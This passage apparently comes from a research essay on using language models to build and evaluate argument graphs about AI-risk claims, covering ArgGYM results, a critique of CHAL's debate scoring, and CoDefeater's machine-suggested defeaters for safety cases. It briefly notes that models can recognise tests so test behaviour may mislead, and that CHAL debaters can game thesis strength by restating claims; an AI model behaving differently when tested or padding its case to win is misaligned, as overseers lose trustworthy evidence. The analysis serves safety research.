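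| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3 | 58.8 | 26.2 | 50.1 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 |

Many of the failed answers were nearly right. When Qwen3.5 27B had to give the status of several claims, its average score with partial credit was 89%, but it got every status right in only 36% of problems. One wrong status can ruin an analysis. In the running example, a model that judged B to F correctly but still labelled A as in would get five of the six statuses right but reach the wrong conclusion about power-seeking.

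Even Gemini 3.8 Flash fully explained why an argument failed in only 57.5% of cases, which is a concern for anyone who asks a model why a conclusion no longer holds. The gap in performance between the two principles for ranking arguments also matters, because Prakken recommends the weakest-link principle for empirical reasoning such as forecasts. However, the two sets of problems were not matched, and some models did better under weakest-link on some tasks.

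Deveci and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the checking program's results as rewards. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20% to 53%. Most of the gain came from tasks that ask for an addition, where success rose from 24% to 80%, compared with 16% to 27% on tasks that ask for an analysis. The training did not improve the model's results on Belief-R, a test in ordinary language of whether a model withdraws a conclusion when new evidence calls for it. The model almost never did so, before or after training.

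### Claims with no known answer

These results are weak evidence about claims such as "advanced agents will seek power", because the largest gains came from starting with a model's estimate of whether the claim is true. That estimate often reflects knowledge of the answer when the claim is factual, but on an open question about AI risk it reflects whatever mixture of views the model picked up in training. The analysis would then start from an opinion that is itself in dispute.

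The claims labelled "uncertain" in Freedman and colleagues' balanced set do not settle the matter. They came from a collection of debate topics, while the true and false claims came from a general-knowledge dataset, so a model could have learned to recognise controversial topics by their style. A system could also answer "uncertain" to every contested question about AI, and match the label each time, without identifying any consideration that matters. Han and colleagues' debates concern disputed questions, but most of the labels record who won or persuaded an audience, which is not always the better-supported side.

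Forecasts that resolve within a few years would be a better test, because a model cannot already know the answers. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) illustrates its tool with one such forecast, that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. A long record of these forecasts, made with and without argument trees, would show whether the trees help.

### CHAL and the strength of a thesis

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* presents CHAL, a system for questions on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Several copies of a language model each defend a thesis from an assigned outlook, such as empiricism. Each copy keeps a structured record of its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and gives each item a strength. No claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. The copies challenge one another's records, and a separate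 adjudicator model decides each exchange. A copy that loses must weaken part of its record.

The strength of a thesis is the average strength of its n active claims, multiplied by a factor for breadth:

s = (average claim strength) × n / (n + 1).

A thesis with ten claims at 0.6 scores 0.6 × 10/11, or about 0.545, which is higher than the 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 for a thesis with one claim at 0.9.

The average times n is the sum of the claim strengths, so the formula divides that sum by n + 1. Adding any claim stronger than the thesis's current strength therefore makes the thesis stronger. If its defender adds a mediocre claim at 0.5, the thesis rises from 0.45 to about 0.47. If the defender instead states the original claim in three ways and each version keeps its strength of 0.9, the thesis rises to 0.675.

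CHAL's formula rewards breadth, which makes some sense because several independent reasons are safer than one. But a single decisive argument can never take a thesis above 0.5, and the formula does not distinguish independent reasons from premises that must all be true. If we enter Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities as claim strengths, the thesis scores 0.55, or 0.41 if each claim depends on the one before. CHAL's strengths are supposed to be readable as degrees of belief, but the thesis's score clearly can't be read that way, since multiplying the same probabilities gives 5%.

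The challenges are meant to limit inflated claims, and a copy may not raise the strength of its existing claims on its own initiative. But it may add new claims, and the program shows it how much an extra claim would gain.

The adjudicator's values mattered more than the arguments. An empiricist debated a supernaturalist on whether free will exists, in ten debates per setting, all using OpenAI's o4-mini. Though the arguments were similar, the empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic, and the supernaturalist did better when it scored only ethics. Whether agents will seek power is a factual question, so the ethics score should have no weight in debates about it. Even without that score, as the paper acknowledges, the adjudicator keeps whatever values it learned in training.

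The skill of the debaters can also decide the result, as Ng and colleagues found using a different debate format and questions with known answers. Two small models, Llama and Phi, argued for and against the correct answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge was right 82% to 84% of the time when Llama defended the correct answer, but only 59% to 68% when Phi did. In a debate about AI risk, no one could tell from the verdict whether the winner had a stronger case or was just better at debating.

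### Machine-written defeaters

Models may be more useful for suggesting objections than for deciding between them, because a person can discard a bad suggestion. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar et al. (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases, with no other information about the systems. The case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider listed 103 defeaters, and the case for a small drone's battery listed 20. For each case, the defeaters GPT-3.5 suggested fully matched more than half of those listed and partly matched over a third.

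The model also suggested five plausible defeaters that were missing from the battery case. One was that the drone might have to dodge something repeatedly, such as attacking birds, which does happen. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched. The match rates measure how many known defeaters the model found, but not how many useless suggestions an engineer would have to read to find them.

The defeaters it missed tended to be objections to an assumption behind the claim. One claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and the engineers had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor. Argument E of the running example is the same kind of objection, because D assumes that behaviour in tests is representative. A current model would very likely suggest E, since researchers have written so much about models that recognise tests, but it would be harder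 for a model to suggest objections to assumptions that nobody has yet questioned in print.

According to Gohar and Lutz, a separate 2024 study examined GPT-4's understanding of eliminative argumentation and defeaters but left empirical validation for later. The more recent ArgBench tested a related skill, writing counterarguments. Three people rated models' replies to 50 online arguments on a five-point scale. The best model, Mistral-22b, averaged 3.5 for opposing the argument but only 2.7 for relevance.

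In ArgGYM, the small model that Deveci and colleagues trained could defeat a given claim in about nine out of ten problems. An answer there only needs to have the right effect on the graph, but an objection in a safety case also needs to be credible.

### Dividing the work

The solver should run the semantics, since language models make many mistakes at this and the solver makes almost none. Models are better used to draft the graph by finding arguments in long texts, proposing arrows and suggesting defeaters. It helps to run the extraction several times, or with different models, and have a person review the arrows that differ between runs.

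People have to decide whether each argument is relevant and credible, but they can't check everything in a large graph. They can use the deletion check to choose which arguments to examine first. If the graph has base scores, a person should set the base score of any contested claim openly, or leave it at 0.5, because that score can affect the verdict more than the arguments do.

ArgLLM-App already supports part of this. Users can change a base score or add an attacker or supporter, and the program recalculates the verdict. Dejl and colleagues limit the generated trees to two levels below the claim to avoid overloading people. For the claim that advanced agents will seek power, two levels would fit A, B, D and E but not C or F, so someone would have to add the exchange about commercial pressure and liability law by hand.
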